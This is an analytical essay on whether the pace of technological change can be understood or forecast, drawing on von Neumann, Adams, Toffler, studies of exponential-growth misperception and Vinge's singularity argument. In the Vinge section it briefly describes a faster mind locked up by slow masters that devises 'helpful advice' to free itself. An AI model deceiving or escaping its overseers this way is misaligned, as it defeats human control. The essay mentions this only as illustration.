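# Can the Pace of Technological Change Be Understood and Predicted?

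## What it means to comprehend or predict a rate of change

Research budgets, power grids, school curricula and weapons programmes take years or decades to pay off, so the people who plan them rely on some forecast of technology. An old objection holds that no such forecast can be had. Technology now changes too fast, or will soon come from minds too far above the human level, for anyone to understand where it is heading. The objection may be called the incomprehensibility argument, and it has five steps:

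1. Technological change accelerates.
2. People and institutions need time to understand a new technology, and that time does not shrink much.
3. So change comes to outrun understanding.
4. Nobody can predict what nobody understands.
5. So long-range planning is futile.

Premises 3 and 5 are strictly conclusions, but each goes further than the lines above it, and a critic can reject either one separately.

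The argument is usually traced to a remark by the mathematician and computer pioneer John von Neumann. *John von Neumann* (Ulam, 1958), an obituary by his friend, recalls a conversation about the ever faster progress of technology, which seemed to approach "some essential singularity in the history of the race" beyond which human affairs as people knew them could not continue. The words are Ulam's paraphrase, and he told the physicist Robert Oppenheimer in their correspondence that he had written the first draft "in haste" (Oppenheimer and Ulam, 1957), so the exact wording should not be given much weight. The remark concerns whether human life can go on in its present form, not whether anyone can foresee what follows. The claim about foresight became prominent later, when *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) described a point at which existing models "must be discarded".

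Von Neumann's own essay, *Can we survive technology?* (1955), comes closer to the full argument. He held that technological evolution was still accelerating, and that human reaction times and habits fix most time scales. Because people did not speed up, he reasoned, faster machines mainly enlarged the scale of what people did in a given time, until operations began to fill the whole earth. In war, a minor nuclear invention could now be decisive before anyone had time to devise a countermeasure. In lines excerpted in *John von Neumann on how to safely progress with technology*, he wrote that what remained was a string of small "day-to-day — or perhaps year-to-year" measures. That is a mild form of premise 5, and a stronger form still circulates. In December 2025 *Fortune*, which had published the essay, ran a headline in which LinkedIn's chief executive called five-year career plans "outdated"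 given the pace of AI.

Defenders and critics disagree over different steps of the argument. Those who argue from speed defend premises 1 to 3 as stated. Those who argue from superior minds don't need to assume acceleration, because they hold that extra time to study a mind far enough above ours would not help us understand it. A third group sets understanding aside and argues that anyone who predicts a discovery in detail has already made it, which would make new knowledge unforeseeable even in a century of slow change.

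Most of the critics attack premise 4. People who work with measured trends reply that a forecaster can extend a regular curve without knowing what drives it, and their data can also be used to test premise 1. Advocates of partial foresight deny that ignorance about some features of the future implies ignorance about all of them. The physicist Michael Nielsen disputed the step from dominant machines to unpredictability, which he called the "Incomprehensibility Hypothesis." Planners who look for policies that do acceptably well across many futures can accept premises 1 through 4 and still reject premise 5.

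### Rate, content and consequences

"Predicting technology" covers three tasks: predicting how fast a measured quantity will grow, such as the number of calculations a dollar buys; which inventions will appear; and how those inventions will affect society. Skill at one task is weak evidence of skill at the others.

The 1955 essay considers both the content of technological change and its consequences. Von Neumann correctly expected computers to take over elaborate industrial control and planning. He also thought that energy might be free within a few decades and that people would probably intervene in weather and climate on a vast scale, but neither happened. He was far more guarded about consequences, and wrote that it would be presumptuous to say firmly whether war would come before 1980. His reason, in a passage reprinted in the Institute for Advanced Study's *Of Historical Note*, was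 that even small technological changes transform political and social relationships in ways that are "not a priori predictable", and that most first guesses are wrong. His own guesses only partly support this. As Ulam remembered it, von Neumann's forecasts of the events leading to the Second World War were mostly correct, but he wrongly expected another calamity almost immediately afterwards.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom draws a similar line between content and consequences. *The Future of Humanity* (Bostrom, 2009) argues that the basic capabilities humanity will eventually attain may be somewhat foreseeable, since physics constrains what is possible. How people will use a capability, or whether they will use it at all, depends on law, culture, individual choices, chance and the order in which technologies arrive.

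### Two senses of comprehension

Premises 2 to 4 depend on the meaning of "understand", which has at least two senses. One is an intuitive sense of how fast things are moving and what is likely to come next. The other is an explanatory model, a set of stated assumptions from which the behaviour follows.

People are bad at judging growth by intuition. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) quotes the inventor Ray Kurzweil's complaint that "unexamined intuition" leads people to expect change to continue at the rate they have most recently experienced, even if they have lived long enough to see the pace pick up. Broderick (2012) reproduces another writer's sketch of four ways to continue a rising curve. It could level off at once, level off a little later through diminishing returns, continue in a straight line at its current slope, or keep getting steeper. The writer attributes the first two to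 common sense and the third to bolder minds, and insists that the fourth is correct. But the fourth is not much better founded than the others unless it comes with a mechanism, and mechanisms that flatten curves are fairly common, such as resources running out or easy discoveries being used up.

Intuition can also fail when the underlying process is very simple. *An overview of models of technological singularity* (Sandberg, 2009) formalises a suggestion by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. Suppose machine ability grows linearly, as $a + bt$, while human ability stays fixed, and people barely notice differences far below the human level but are very sensitive to differences near it, so that the ability they perceive behaves like $e^{a+bt}$. They will see almost no progress for years and then be surprised by a sudden leap, although machine ability grew at a constant rate throughout. Anyone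 who had the equation could have predicted when the leap would come.

### Where understanding and prediction come apart

Premise 4 is false as a general rule. Medieval observers tabulated high water at London Bridge centuries before Newton explained the tides by the pull of the Moon and the Sun. They had no correct theory, but their long, regular record was enough for a ship's master.

Earthquakes are the opposite case, because geologists understand well how strain builds up along a fault until the rock slips, but nobody can name the day of the next large earthquake. Transpolitica's *What is the Singularity?* recounts how the nineteenth-century physicist James Clerk Maxwell described such situations in general. He called them singular points and gave the example of a rock balanced on a mountainside, where an imperceptible deviation decides which of two valleys the rock falls into, so we can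 understand the mechanics and still be unable to predict the outcome.

There is a more exact version in Sandberg's survey, from a model by Hamacher in which supply and demand set price and quantity in turn, each period's price fixing the next period's quantity. For some supply and demand curves the sequence is chaotic. If a small initial error $e_0$ grows at a rate $\lambda$, its size after time $t$ is about $e_0 e^{\lambda t}$, and the forecast becomes worthless once the error reaches some size $E$. That happens at

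$$t = \frac{\ln(E/e_0)}{\lambda}.$$

A prediction horizon is the time beyond which a given forecaster does no better than an uninformed guess. Better data extend it only a little. If errors double every year, measuring ten times more accurately extends the horizon by about 3.3 years. The horizon exists even when the forecaster knows the equations completely.

So a defender of the argument needs to replace premise 4 with the narrower claim that technology in particular offers no regularities reliable enough to use without a theory. A critic also has to show more than that people can understand a technology, since they could understand it and still be unable to predict what it will do or when.

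### Predictability as a matter of degree

Bostrom treats predictability as a matter of degree, though both sides sometimes write as if a future were either predictable or not. For him, even ruling out a single scenario counts as some predictability, as does having some basis for giving different probabilities to different outcomes or for criticising one set of probabilities as less reasonable than another. Predictability also doesn't always decrease the further ahead one looks. It may be impossible to say where a traveller will be one hour into a journey, but safe to predict that she will have arrived after five.

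By this standard, a forecast is informative if it justifies assigning unequal probabilities to different outcomes. Seismologists who cannot predict the date of an earthquake can still say that one fault is more likely than another to slip in the next thirty years, and a city can write its building code accordingly.

Unequal probabilities need justification, because anybody can write down unequal numbers. An uninformed guess also depends on how the possibilities are divided. Asked whether some invention will arrive by 2100, a person with no information might say fifty-fifty. Offered three options (by 2050, between 2050 and 2100, or not by then), the same person might give each a third, which puts the chance of arrival by 2100 at two thirds even though the person has learned nothing. Anyone who claims that a forecast beats ignorance therefore has to state how they divided the possibilities,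 and ideally should support the claim with a record of past forecasts made in the same way.

### The mathematics of growth

The ambiguity in Premise 1 is easiest to see in symbols. Let $X$ be some measure of technology, and let its growth rate be its increase per year divided by its current size.

Linear growth adds the same amount $b$ every year, so $X = X_0 + bt$, and the growth rate $b/X$ falls as $X$ gets larger. Exponential growth has a constant growth rate $g$, so $X' = gX$, where $X'$ is the increase per unit of time. The solution is $X = X_0e^{gt}$. Setting $e^{gT} = 2$ gives the doubling time, $T = (\ln 2)/g$, or roughly $0.69/g$. At a growth rate of 7 per cent a year, a quantity doubles in just under ten years.

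Now take a quantity that doubles every two years. In ten years it doubles five times, growing by a factor of 32. If it starts at 1, it gains 1 in the first two years and 16 in the last two. A single growth rate, $g$, describes the whole path, so growth has not accelerated in the strict sense of a rise in $g$, though it will look like acceleration to anyone living through it.

For growth that does accelerate in the strict sense, Sandberg uses the equation

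$$X' = gX^{\varphi}.$$

Dividing by $X$ gives a growth rate of $gX^{\varphi-1}$, which is constant when $\varphi = 1$ (exponential growth) and rises with $X$ when $\varphi > 1$. With $\varphi = 2$, the solution is $X = X_0/(1 - gX_0t)$, which goes to infinity at the finite time $t = 1/(gX_0)$.

The philosopher David Chalmers (2016), following Solomonoff and Yudkowsky, gives an example that fits this curve. Suppose computing speed doubles with every two years of design work, and the designers are programs running on the newest computers. The first doubling takes two years. The designers then run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, then six months, then three months. The series 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … adds up to four years.

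| Growth from 1, with a first doubling in two years | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 3.5 | Year 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 2 | 2.5 | 2.75 | 6 |
| Exponential | 2 | 2.8 | 3.4 | 32 |
| Faster than exponential ($\varphi = 2$) | 2 | 4 | 8 | none (infinite at year 4) |

No real quantity reaches infinity, so when a model predicts that one will, Sandberg takes this as a sign that the model is being used outside its domain and that some neglected factor will take over. His real-world example is human population, which seemed to follow a curve of this type but has not since 1970. A growth rate can also keep rising without the quantity ever becoming infinite. If $X' = (1 + \ln X)X$, the doubling time keeps shrinking but $X$ stays finite at every date. If the logarithm is squared, $X$ becomes infinite in finite time. Data from the early part of the curve might not be enough to distinguish the two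 cases.

This affects the step from premises 1 and 2 to premise 3. Suppose that understanding takes four years, so that people always work with a four-year-old picture. If technology doubles every two years, its level is always four times the level in that picture, even as the absolute gap widens. The ratio grows only under strict acceleration. A defender of premise 3 must therefore show either that growth rates are rising or that the widening absolute gap prevents understanding. The evidence for rising rates is mixed. In the economist Robin Hanson's reconstruction of world output, the growth rate stays roughly constant within each long era, which, as Sandberg notes, contradicts the claim of recent acceleration.

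### What "singularity" means

Writers on both sides use von Neumann's word "singularity" to mean different things. Sandberg counts nine meanings in the literature and blames their conflation for much misunderstanding. His earlier, simpler classification has three.

"Transcendence" means that humans or their successors become something beyond the human, through augmentation or by moving minds into computers. The "inflexion point" is the singularity as the moment of fastest change, after which change slows. In logistic growth, $X' = r(K - X)X$, for example, the quantity $X$ grows almost exponentially at first, grows fastest when it reaches half of its ceiling $K$, and then slows as it approaches $K$. The "prediction horizon" is the date past which people can no longer predict or understand much of what is going on.

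The incomprehensibility argument depends on the prediction horizon, the only one of these ideas that is a claim about knowledge. The prediction horizon does not follow from the others. A society could pass an inflexion point on a curve that its statisticians had fitted decades earlier, and Hamacher's price model has a prediction horizon without involving superhuman minds.

People still use the word "singularity" loosely. In May 2026 Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, asked how to get his mind right "with living through the singularity". In *Import AI 458*, Clark (2026) suggested starting by describing in detail how AI was already changing his life and seeing what could be learned from that. He was using the word for rapid change that a person can still observe and learn from, which is not what Vinge meant by it.

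## The case that technology changes too fast to be understood

Technology could change too fast to be understood even without superhuman minds, if inventions arrive faster than ordinary people and institutions can work out what they mean. The American historian Henry Adams made this argument with numbers half a century before von Neumann's essay.

*A Law of Acceleration* (Adams, 1904), a chapter of Adams's autobiography, uses coal to measure progress. Adams roughly estimated that the useful power the world drew from coal doubled every ten years between 1840 and 1900, a 64-fold increase. By his estimate, each ton also gave three to four times the power at the end of that period that it had given at the start, so the tonnage had to grow only 16- to 21-fold. He applied the same rate to ocean steamers. A passenger in 1905 could cross the ocean on a 30,000-horsepower steamer, and halving that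 figure every ten years gave 234 horsepower for 1835, which he thought accurate enough.

Growth with a fixed doubling time is exponential, but it is not acceleration in the strict sense, because the doubling time does not shorten. Adams got acceleration by supposing that power had doubled more slowly in the eighteenth century, every 25 or 50 years. He had no data for this and wrote that the exact period mattered little.

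He was more interested in how the doubling affected people. An average mind "had succumbed already in 1850", he wrote, and only one or two hundred people in the world could follow the mathematics of the newest science. If complexity went on doubling, even mathematics would soon be inadequate. He expected the past to offer few useful lessons, and thought that an American of 1900 trying to educate the American of 2000 would be working blind. But he did not say that understanding would fail. The mind had always managed to react so far, though now "it would need to jump."

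### Adams's square roots

Five years later Adams tried to calculate when the jump would come. His essay "The Rule of Phase Applied to History", dated January 1909 and printed in *The Degradation of the Democratic Dogma*, treats human thought as a substance that passes through phases, as water passes from ice to liquid to steam. He assumed a "law of squares", under which each phase lasts the square root of the number of years the previous one lasted.

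Henry Adams dated the Mechanical Phase, the age of Galileo and Newton, from 1600 to 1900, and calculated the length of each phase in years as the square root of the one before. The Religious Phase that came first had therefore lasted 300 × 300, or 90,000 years. The Electric Phase would last √300, or about 17 years, and end in 1917. An "Ethereal Phase" would then last √17, or about four years, and thought would reach "the limit of its possibilities" in 1921. If the Mechanical Phase ran to 2000 instead, the next two phases would last 20 years and about four and a half, and thought would reach its limit in about 2025.

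The calculation fails because its answer depends on the unit of time. Three hundred years is 3,600 months, and the square root of 3,600 months is 60 months, or five years.

| Unit in which the 300 years are counted | Electric Phase | Ethereal Phase | End of the series |
|---|---|---|---|
| Months | 5 years | 8 months | 1905 |
| Years (Adams's choice) | 17 years | 4 years | 1921 |
| Decades | 55 years | 23 years | 1978 |
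| Centuries | 173 years | 132 years | about 2205 |

If the calculation is done in months instead of years, it puts the limit of thought more than three years before Adams wrote the essay. Using months also changes his alternative date from 2025, which may seem strikingly close to the present, to 2006. In either unit, the "limit" is only the point where Adams stopped, because the series never ends. The square root of a number greater than one is itself greater than one, so the four-year phase is followed by one of two years, then one of about seventeen months, and so on, with every phase lasting more than a year.

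Adams did say he was guessing "merely for the amusement of guessing", and that a physicist would have to supply the real law. But the coal series, which rested on something measurable, did not hold up either. Ten more doublings would have multiplied the useful power from coal about a thousandfold by 2000. World tonnage grew less than tenfold over the century, and better engines and power stations made up only a small part of the difference. The transhumanist writer Alexander Chislenko suggested in 1998 that such choices go wrong because people fix on whatever quantity is growing most strikingly at the time, which is often about to peak. He said they had watched population, then energy, then the expansion into space, then computing, each time forgetting their excitement about the last.

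Adams's remarks about comprehension are more convincing than his arithmetic. He wrote in the phase essay that an ordinary reader in 1850 could follow the chemist Humphry Davy or Darwin, but not James Clerk Maxwell on electromagnetism. That was probably true at the time. But Maxwell's theory of 1865 had twenty equations, and in the 1880s Oliver Heaviside rewrote them as the four that physics undergraduates now learn in a term or two. The same knowledge became much easier to acquire, which premise 2 does not allow for.

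### Too fast for whom?

*Future Shock* (1970), a bestseller by the American writer Alvin Toffler, based the argument on psychology rather than physics. Toffler divided the last 50,000 years into about 800 lifetimes of 62 years each. He wrote that people spent some 650 of them in caves, and that most of the goods in daily use appeared only in the 800th. He used the term "future shock" for the stress and disorientation people suffer when they have to absorb too much change in too short a time.

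Part of Toffler's evidence came from the psychiatrist Thomas Holmes, whose research linked illness to the number of major changes in a person's recent life. But the most heavily weighted changes on Holmes's scale were events like divorce and the death of a spouse. His research shows that upheaval can make people ill, but not that new technology does, or that it prevents anyone from understanding where things are going. Toffler himself still saw a use for planning. He wanted much more long-range forecasting, and public assemblies to debate it.

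Neither Adams nor Toffler said very precisely whose understanding fails, but Chislenko was more specific. He preferred "Concept Horizon" to "singularity" because a horizon depends on the observer. Different people reach it at different times, and it moves as they move. He thought most people had already reached it. They had no working model of where technology was heading, and would find the future about as confusing as the present, only faster. Meanwhile, research organisations might build better models of the whole system than anyone had before.

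If Chislenko is right, the claim that technology changes too fast to be understood needs to specify by whom. Technology may change too fast for voters to understand but not for engineers. The planners in premise 5 are somewhere between the two, and they can hire engineers to explain what they don't understand.

### The assessment lag

The speed argument is strongest as a claim about delay. Suppose researchers need five years to find out how a technology affects its users, and a new generation of the technology appears every two and a half years. By the time the researchers report, the product they studied is two generations old. The results of a second study, started immediately, will also arrive two generations late, however capable and well informed the researchers are.

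If an assessment takes $A$ years and a generation of technology lasts $G$ years, the findings are $A/G$ generations out of date when they appear. For a five-year assessment, shortening the generation from thirty months to fifteen raises the delay from two generations to four.

How much this matters depends on how well findings carry over. Let $r$ be the share of an assessment's conclusions that remain true when one generation replaces another. Then the share still true on publication is

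$$r^{A/G}.$$

If nine tenths of the conclusions survive each replacement, a report that is two generations late is still 81 per cent right, and one that is four generations late is 66 per cent right. If only half survive, the figures are 25 per cent and 6 per cent. Both survival rates are illustrative. What engineers learned about seat belts from the cars of one decade still applied to the cars of the next. Much less of a security audit applies once developers have rewritten the program.

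So a defender of premise 3 has to show that new generations of a technology differ from old ones in the features that determine their effects, which will be true of only some technologies. A short product cycle isn't enough to show this, because frequent new versions do little harm to understanding if those features stay much the same. When the features do change, even infrequent new versions can do a lot of harm.

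### How people misjudge exponential growth

A second source of delay is that people do not notice how fast things are growing. Suppose a pollution index reads 3, 7, 20, 55 and 148 in five successive years. Each reading is about 2.7 times the one before, and if the pattern continues, the index will reach 22,026 five years later. In 1975 the psychologists Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria gave people problems like this one, and the guesses were far too low.

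*Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data* (Wagenaar and Timmers, 1978) describes the error with a simple model. If the true series grows as $e^{bx}$, people expect it to keep growing exponentially, but at a rate of $\beta b$, with $\beta$ typically below 0.2. With $\beta$ at 0.2, someone who continued the pollution series from 148 would guess about 400. Showing people more points on the curve did not improve their guesses.

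Hamann (2022), however, reviewed the 1975 experiment in *On getting it right by being wrong* and judged it "seriously flawed", although researchers cite it more and more. The size of the error in the early work should therefore carry little weight. The direction of the error is better established, because later researchers found it again with other methods. Ciccione, Sablé-Meyer and Dehaene (2022) asked 521 people to extend trends in scatterplots. Participants extended straight lines precisely and with little bias, but consistently underestimated noisy exponential growth, whether they pointed to a position on the graph or gave a number.

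*Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing* (Lammers and colleagues, 2020) tested how well people perceive exponential growth in a real series, coronavirus cases. Americans estimated the number of cases on each of the five days from 17 to 21 March 2020, so they were recalling the week just past rather than forecasting. Their average estimates rose in nearly a straight line, too high for the first three days and too low for the last two, and understated growth over the period by 45.7 per cent.

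How an expert describes the growth greatly affects people's estimates. *Intuition and exponential growth* (Schonger and Sele, 2021) gave one group the daily growth rate of an epidemic and another group the equivalent doubling time. Both groups estimated the number of cases under slow and fast growth, and then how many cases people would avoid by reducing the fast rate to the slow one.

| Question | Correct answer (approx.) | Median guess, told the growth rate | Median guess, told the doubling time | Share biased, growth rate | Share biased, doubling time |
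|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow growth (9% a day, or doubling in 8 days) | 13,000 | 5,000 | 15,000 | 65% | 41% |
| Fast growth (26% a day, or doubling in 3 days) | 1,000,000 | 15,000 | 256,000 | 90% | 67% |
| Cases avoided by slowing the growth | 985,000 | 8,600 | 82,000 | 94% | 87% |

When growth was fast, the median guess was too low by a factor of more than sixty among people given the growth rate, and by a factor of about four among people given the doubling time. The smaller error is still serious, but both groups had the same facts in different wording. The participants were highly educated and showed awareness of the bias, so awareness is evidently not enough to avoid it. Most people also don't know how far off they are. In *Misperception of Exponential Growth* (Cordes, Foltice and Langer, 2019), participants in an experiment with incentives strongly overestimated the accuracy of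 their answers.

Other aids work too. In a further study by Lammers and colleagues, described in *Boosting the Understanding and Approval of Anti‐Corona Measures* (2021), people who worked through the arithmetic in steps made smaller errors and were more supportive of social distancing. *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth* (Timmers and Wagenaar, 1977) tested presenting growth as a falling series. For example, a planner can report the length of road per car, which falls, instead of the number of cars per kilometre of road, which rises. People judged the falling series considerably better. A pocket calculator helps less than one might expect because, as Cordes and colleagues point out, it removes mistakes in arithmetic but doesn't correct a mistaken idea of the problem.

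These experiments give the speed argument good evidence about intuitive comprehension but almost none about explanatory comprehension. The people who guessed 15,000 could have calculated the right answer in a few minutes by applying a rule on paper. Their errors were also mostly in the same direction, which makes them easier to correct than random errors. An agency that knows its staff underestimate growth can require them to calculate it.

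Another limitation of most of these studies is that the experimenter decides that the growth will continue and counts lower guesses as mistakes, although nobody outside a laboratory can be sure that it will. A reader of Adams in 1904 who expected coal to fall short of its curve would have been right, but these studies would have counted that guess as biased.

### Checking as a bottleneck

When the number of results grows and the number of people able to check them does not, most results are never assessed. This differs from the lag described so far, which is a fixed delay after which every result is assessed.

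Suppose that reviewers can just keep up with this year's output, and that output then doubles every year while their capacity stays the same. In the fifth year of doubling, they can check only one result in 32. Over those five years, they will have checked five times this year's output and left 57 times this year's output unchecked. Programs that write text, code or proofs make such an imbalance much easier to produce because they can raise output without adding qualified reviewers.

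In mathematics, a single proof has been enough to overwhelm its reviewers. In 1998 Thomas Hales announced a proof that no arrangement of equal spheres is denser than the pyramid in which grocers stack oranges. The proof relied on a large amount of computer calculation. Twelve referees spent several years checking it and reported that they were 99 per cent certain it was correct, but could not certify all of the calculations. Hales then organised a project to write out the whole proof in a form that software could verify line by line, and his team finished in 2014.

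Full verification came sixteen years after the announcement, which supports the speed argument. But a machine ultimately did the checking, and a machine's capacity can grow along with the output. Machine checking works only where a result can be stated exactly. Software can confirm that a proof is valid, but not that the theorem matters or that a working program does something its users will value.

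Human reviewers can also assess a large body of work by checking a random sample. With 400 items, they can estimate the share that are faulty to within about five percentage points, whether there are ten thousand items or ten million. A sample that small will almost certainly miss a single dangerous item among millions. But it lets reviewers measure how reliable a new source of results is, and whether it is improving, without adding reviewers in proportion to its output.

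### Whether anyone keeps up

Damien Sullivan replied to the speed argument in the same 1998 debate. He wrote that progress looks bewildering if you imagine watching it while your own understanding stays fixed. But the people who make new technology, and those who follow it closely, update their understanding as they go, and he saw no reason to think that they, of all people, would lose track of what they were doing.

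He also doubted that learning has to be as slow as it is. He had learned algebra at ten and calculus at thirteen without feeling especially gifted, while his school repeated addition and ancient Mesopotamia year after year. If much of the time people spend on learning is wasted, premise 2 describes a habit rather than a limit on how fast people can learn. But one person's schooling is weak evidence, and he may have been more gifted than he thought.

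Still, Sullivan's main point seems right as far as it goes, because every new device has makers and somebody usually understands how it works. But people at the frontier of one field are ordinary members of the public in most others. Adams's one or two hundred mathematicians could follow the new physics, but that gave them no special insight into how electricity would change the cotton trade.

Robin Hanson answered that even if one person can cope with only so much complexity, no such limit applies to humanity collectively. He argued that groups already understand and run systems, such as airlines, that no single member could.

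Division of labour is a good reply where a problem divides neatly among specialists, but a weaker one where the important effects come from combinations of fields. Ten fields make 45 possible pairs, and a hundred make 4,950. Doubling the number of fields roughly quadruples the number of pairs, so if the number of experts only doubles, there are half as many experts per pair. Most pairs will be of no interest to anyone, but nobody knows in advance which ones. Sandberg also observed that as knowledge grows, a project may need specialists from more and more fields, and an overview becomes harder to get. Whether specialists can together understand technological change therefore depends on how often surprises come from within a field and how often from between two, which neither side has counted.

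### Invention is faster than adoption

Perhaps the most effective reply is that a new device changes society only when people use it, and people adopt devices much more slowly than engineers invent them. If so, the pace of invention is the wrong thing to worry about.

The dynamo, Adams's favourite machine, illustrates this. He thought it had sharply changed society's direction from about 1870. *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), by the economist Paul David, shows that American factories were slow to adopt electric power. In 1900 electric motors supplied less than 5 per cent of their mechanical drive, and they did not reach half until around 1920, some forty years after the first central power stations opened. Steam-age factories ran every machine from one engine through shafts and belts, and owners gained little by replacing that engine with a large electric motor. They gained much more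 by putting a motor on each machine and laying out new buildings to suit, but few were willing to scrap a working factory to do it. An investigator who began a five-year study in 1900 would have published it before most of the change happened.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a similar case for AI in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They distinguish between advances in AI methods, the development of products and the adoption of those products, and argue that people, organisations and institutions determine how fast products are adopted.

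This reply has two limits. First, the speed of adoption varies. Planners in 1900 had time because factories needed new walls, but a software company can change a program overnight for everyone who already has it, so the delay may be much shorter in such cases. Second, some technologies have consequences before they are widely used. Von Neumann worried about a minor but decisive nuclear invention, which one government might use once. Slow adoption gives society time to understand technologies whose effects build up with the number of users, but it doesn't protect against technologies that do damage when only a few people have them.

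### The delay that does not shrink

According to Premise 2, people need time to understand a technology, and this time does not shrink much. That is too pessimistic about learning how something works, as Heaviside's four equations suggest. For checking, it depends on whether a machine can take over the work. But the effects of ten years' use take ten years to observe, even with better teaching and better tools. Before 2025, nobody could have measured how a childhood spent among smartphones affects adults, because a child born in 2007, when Apple released the first iPhone, did not turn eighteen until that year. By then the phones and the services on them had changed many times.

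Researchers can shorten such a wait only by using a substitute for direct observation, such as an early sign that usually precedes the later effect or a model built from similar cases. The substitute has to come from past experience, so it is least reliable when the technology is most novel. Premise 3 is true here. If products are replaced before their long-run effects appear, and each differs from the last in ways that matter, direct observation of those effects will always come too late to guide decisions about the current product.

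That is a narrower conclusion than Adams drew, and it still does not establish premise 4. A health ministry that does not yet know how a device affects people over twenty years may still know quite accurately how many people will own one next year, and it can start collecting the data that someone will need in 2045. Adams himself never thought speed prevented prediction. He believed the average mind could already no longer understand the changes, yet he named the year in which thought would reach its limit. He was wrong because he had chosen a law for its convenience, and he could have made that mistake just as easily in a century of little change.

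## The case that minds smarter than ours cannot be foreseen

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University and science fiction writer, did not think speed alone would make the future unpredictable. In his 1993 essay for a NASA-sponsored symposium, he remarked that von Neumann still seemed to have ordinary progress in mind. Ordinary progress, however fast, would leave people with more technology than they ever properly absorbed, which is roughly the conclusion of the argument from speed. Vinge thought forecasters faced a harder problem, because people would soon no longer be the ones inventing.

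### The argument of 1993

The essay starts from the remarkably steady improvement of computer hardware over several decades, which Vinge expected to make greater-than-human intelligence possible. He saw four ways it could arise: an AI program, a large computer network that "wakes up" along with its users, a link between person and computer so close that the two count as one superhuman mind, or a biological improvement of the brain. The first three depend largely on hardware. A friend had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been making such promises for thirty years, so Vinge gave dates, saying he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030.

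He then argued that progress would speed up afterwards. Natural selection tests a new trait by letting animals live or die with it. People can test an idea in their heads first, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster. Machines that ran such simulations at far higher speeds would, he argued, leave humans as far behind as humans had left the other animals. They would also build still better minds, at shorter and shorter intervals. Developments that people had expected in a million years, if ever, would probably come within a century. At that point, he concluded, our models of the future stop working.

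Vinge's comparison with natural selection supports less than he concluded from it. A simulation can replace a real trial only if its rules are already correct, so even a superhuman mind would have to wait for some long-run effects to appear, as people do. His conclusion about models also needs another premise, because someone could accept that progress will speed up and still believe that a model with a higher rate would work. Vinge thinks it wouldn't because of the kind of mind that would be making the progress.

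### Faster minds and different minds

Vinge distinguished two kinds of superhuman mind. One kind, "weak superhumanity", is a human-equivalent mind that runs faster. He asked readers to imagine being locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly than they do. The prisoner would live through about 2,700 years in each of the masters' days. Vinge had little doubt that the prisoner, given some years of his own time, could devise "helpful advice" that would happen to set him free.

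For prediction, weak superhumanity raises the argument from speed in an extreme form. A person could follow any single thought of such a mind, but reading one day's thinking at normal speed would take 2,700 years, so people would have to rely on samples and summaries.

Vinge described "strong superhumanity" as a different kind of mind, one that speed alone would not produce. If someone ran a dog's mind at very high speed, a thousand years of its thoughts would probably not add up to one human insight, unless someone also rewired the dog. Vinge couldn't say exactly what a strongly superhuman mind would be like. He guessed that such minds would exchange thoughts at far higher bandwidths than speech allows, and would copy and merge parts of themselves, so that our idea of a single, separate self would no longer fit. He thought most speculation about superintelligence imagined the weak kind,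 and that the strong kind was the better guide to what would follow.

The dog shows that some minds cannot reach some insights at any speed. The strong version of Vinge's case depends on whether people are in the same position relative to some possible mind, and nobody has settled that question. People, unlike dogs, can write things down and carry out any procedure spelled out in small enough steps, which may mean that no comparable gap separates humans from a greater mind. But a person can carry out a procedure without understanding what it achieves. A clerk could do all the arithmetic inside a translation program by hand and never learn a word of either language.

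### The opaque wall

As evidence that foresight was already failing, Vinge cited his fellow writers of "hard" science fiction, who try to stay consistent with known science. They felt "an opaque wall across the future". They had once set their wildest fantasies millions of years ahead, but now their most careful extrapolations led to the unknowable within decades.

Vinge ran into this problem early, as a fiction writer. In 1966 he published a story about a chimpanzee raised to human intelligence, and he later tried something like a sequel, about the first human with amplified intelligence. *Vingean uncertainty*, an article in Arbital, an online encyclopedia about AI alignment, quotes his account. The editor John Campbell rejected the sequel with a letter that began, "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." In a 1983 magazine piece, excerpted in the Historical Dictionary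 of Science Fiction's *Singularity* entry, Vinge advised that a story set more than a century ahead needed a nuclear war in between to keep the world intelligible. His own solution in *Across Realtime* was to leave the intervening period undescribed. According to the Long Now Foundation's description of the book, its characters are sealed off from time for a while and emerge to find that the rest of humanity has vanished and nobody knows why.

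This is decent evidence about fiction, but a novelist needs far more detail than most planners do. A story requires particular inventions and people who talk and act convincingly among them, whereas an electricity company mainly needs to know roughly how much power its customers will use. Novelists can also write characters cleverer than themselves. Arthur Conan Doyle could spend a week on a deduction that Sherlock Holmes makes in seconds, and he knew the solution before he began. This lets an author imitate a faster mind, but not one with ideas the author could not have had in any amount of time, so the wall applies specifically to strong superhumanity.

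### Using a trend to date the end of prediction

Vinge used a regular trend to predict when regular trends would stop being useful. This can be consistent, just as an engineer who sees a reservoir rising ten centimetres a day can predict when the water will come over the dam without knowing which houses it will reach.

In an essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2007), Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that people are inconsistent if they extend Moore's law, the regular growth in computing power, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI to say what 2099 will be like, but also hold that the acts of such minds are unpredictable. Vinge stops his hardware curve at that arrival, so the complaint does not apply to that part of his essay. But he also predicts that progress afterwards will be much faster, which he could not know if nothing at all could be foreseen. His later claim, in the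 1998 debate with Finney, Hanson and colleagues, was only that progress would become "qualitatively less understandable", which allows for such a prediction.

A more serious weakness in the date is the step from hardware to minds. Vinge reported on a 1992 workshop whose participants disagreed about how much computing a brain does. One minority thought the largest computers were within a factor of a thousand of it. Another thought they might be short by a factor of ten billion. If computing power doubles every two years, the first gap closes within 20 years and the second takes about 66, so the same trend leads to parity in 2012 or 2058. Vinge suspected that with the larger gap the event might never come, because engineers would fail to automate the design work that kept hardware improving.

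In a talk twelve years later, Vinge (2005) gave another way for the forecast to fail. Perhaps the best that software can do grows only with the logarithm of the power of the hardware. If hardware grows as $H = H_0e^{gt}$, then

$$\ln H = \ln H_0 + gt,$$

so exponential growth in hardware would produce only linear growth in what software can do. The curve could stay on schedule for decades while the minds it was supposed to deliver came far too late. (The error could also go the other way, if AI speeds up AI research before it overtakes people.)

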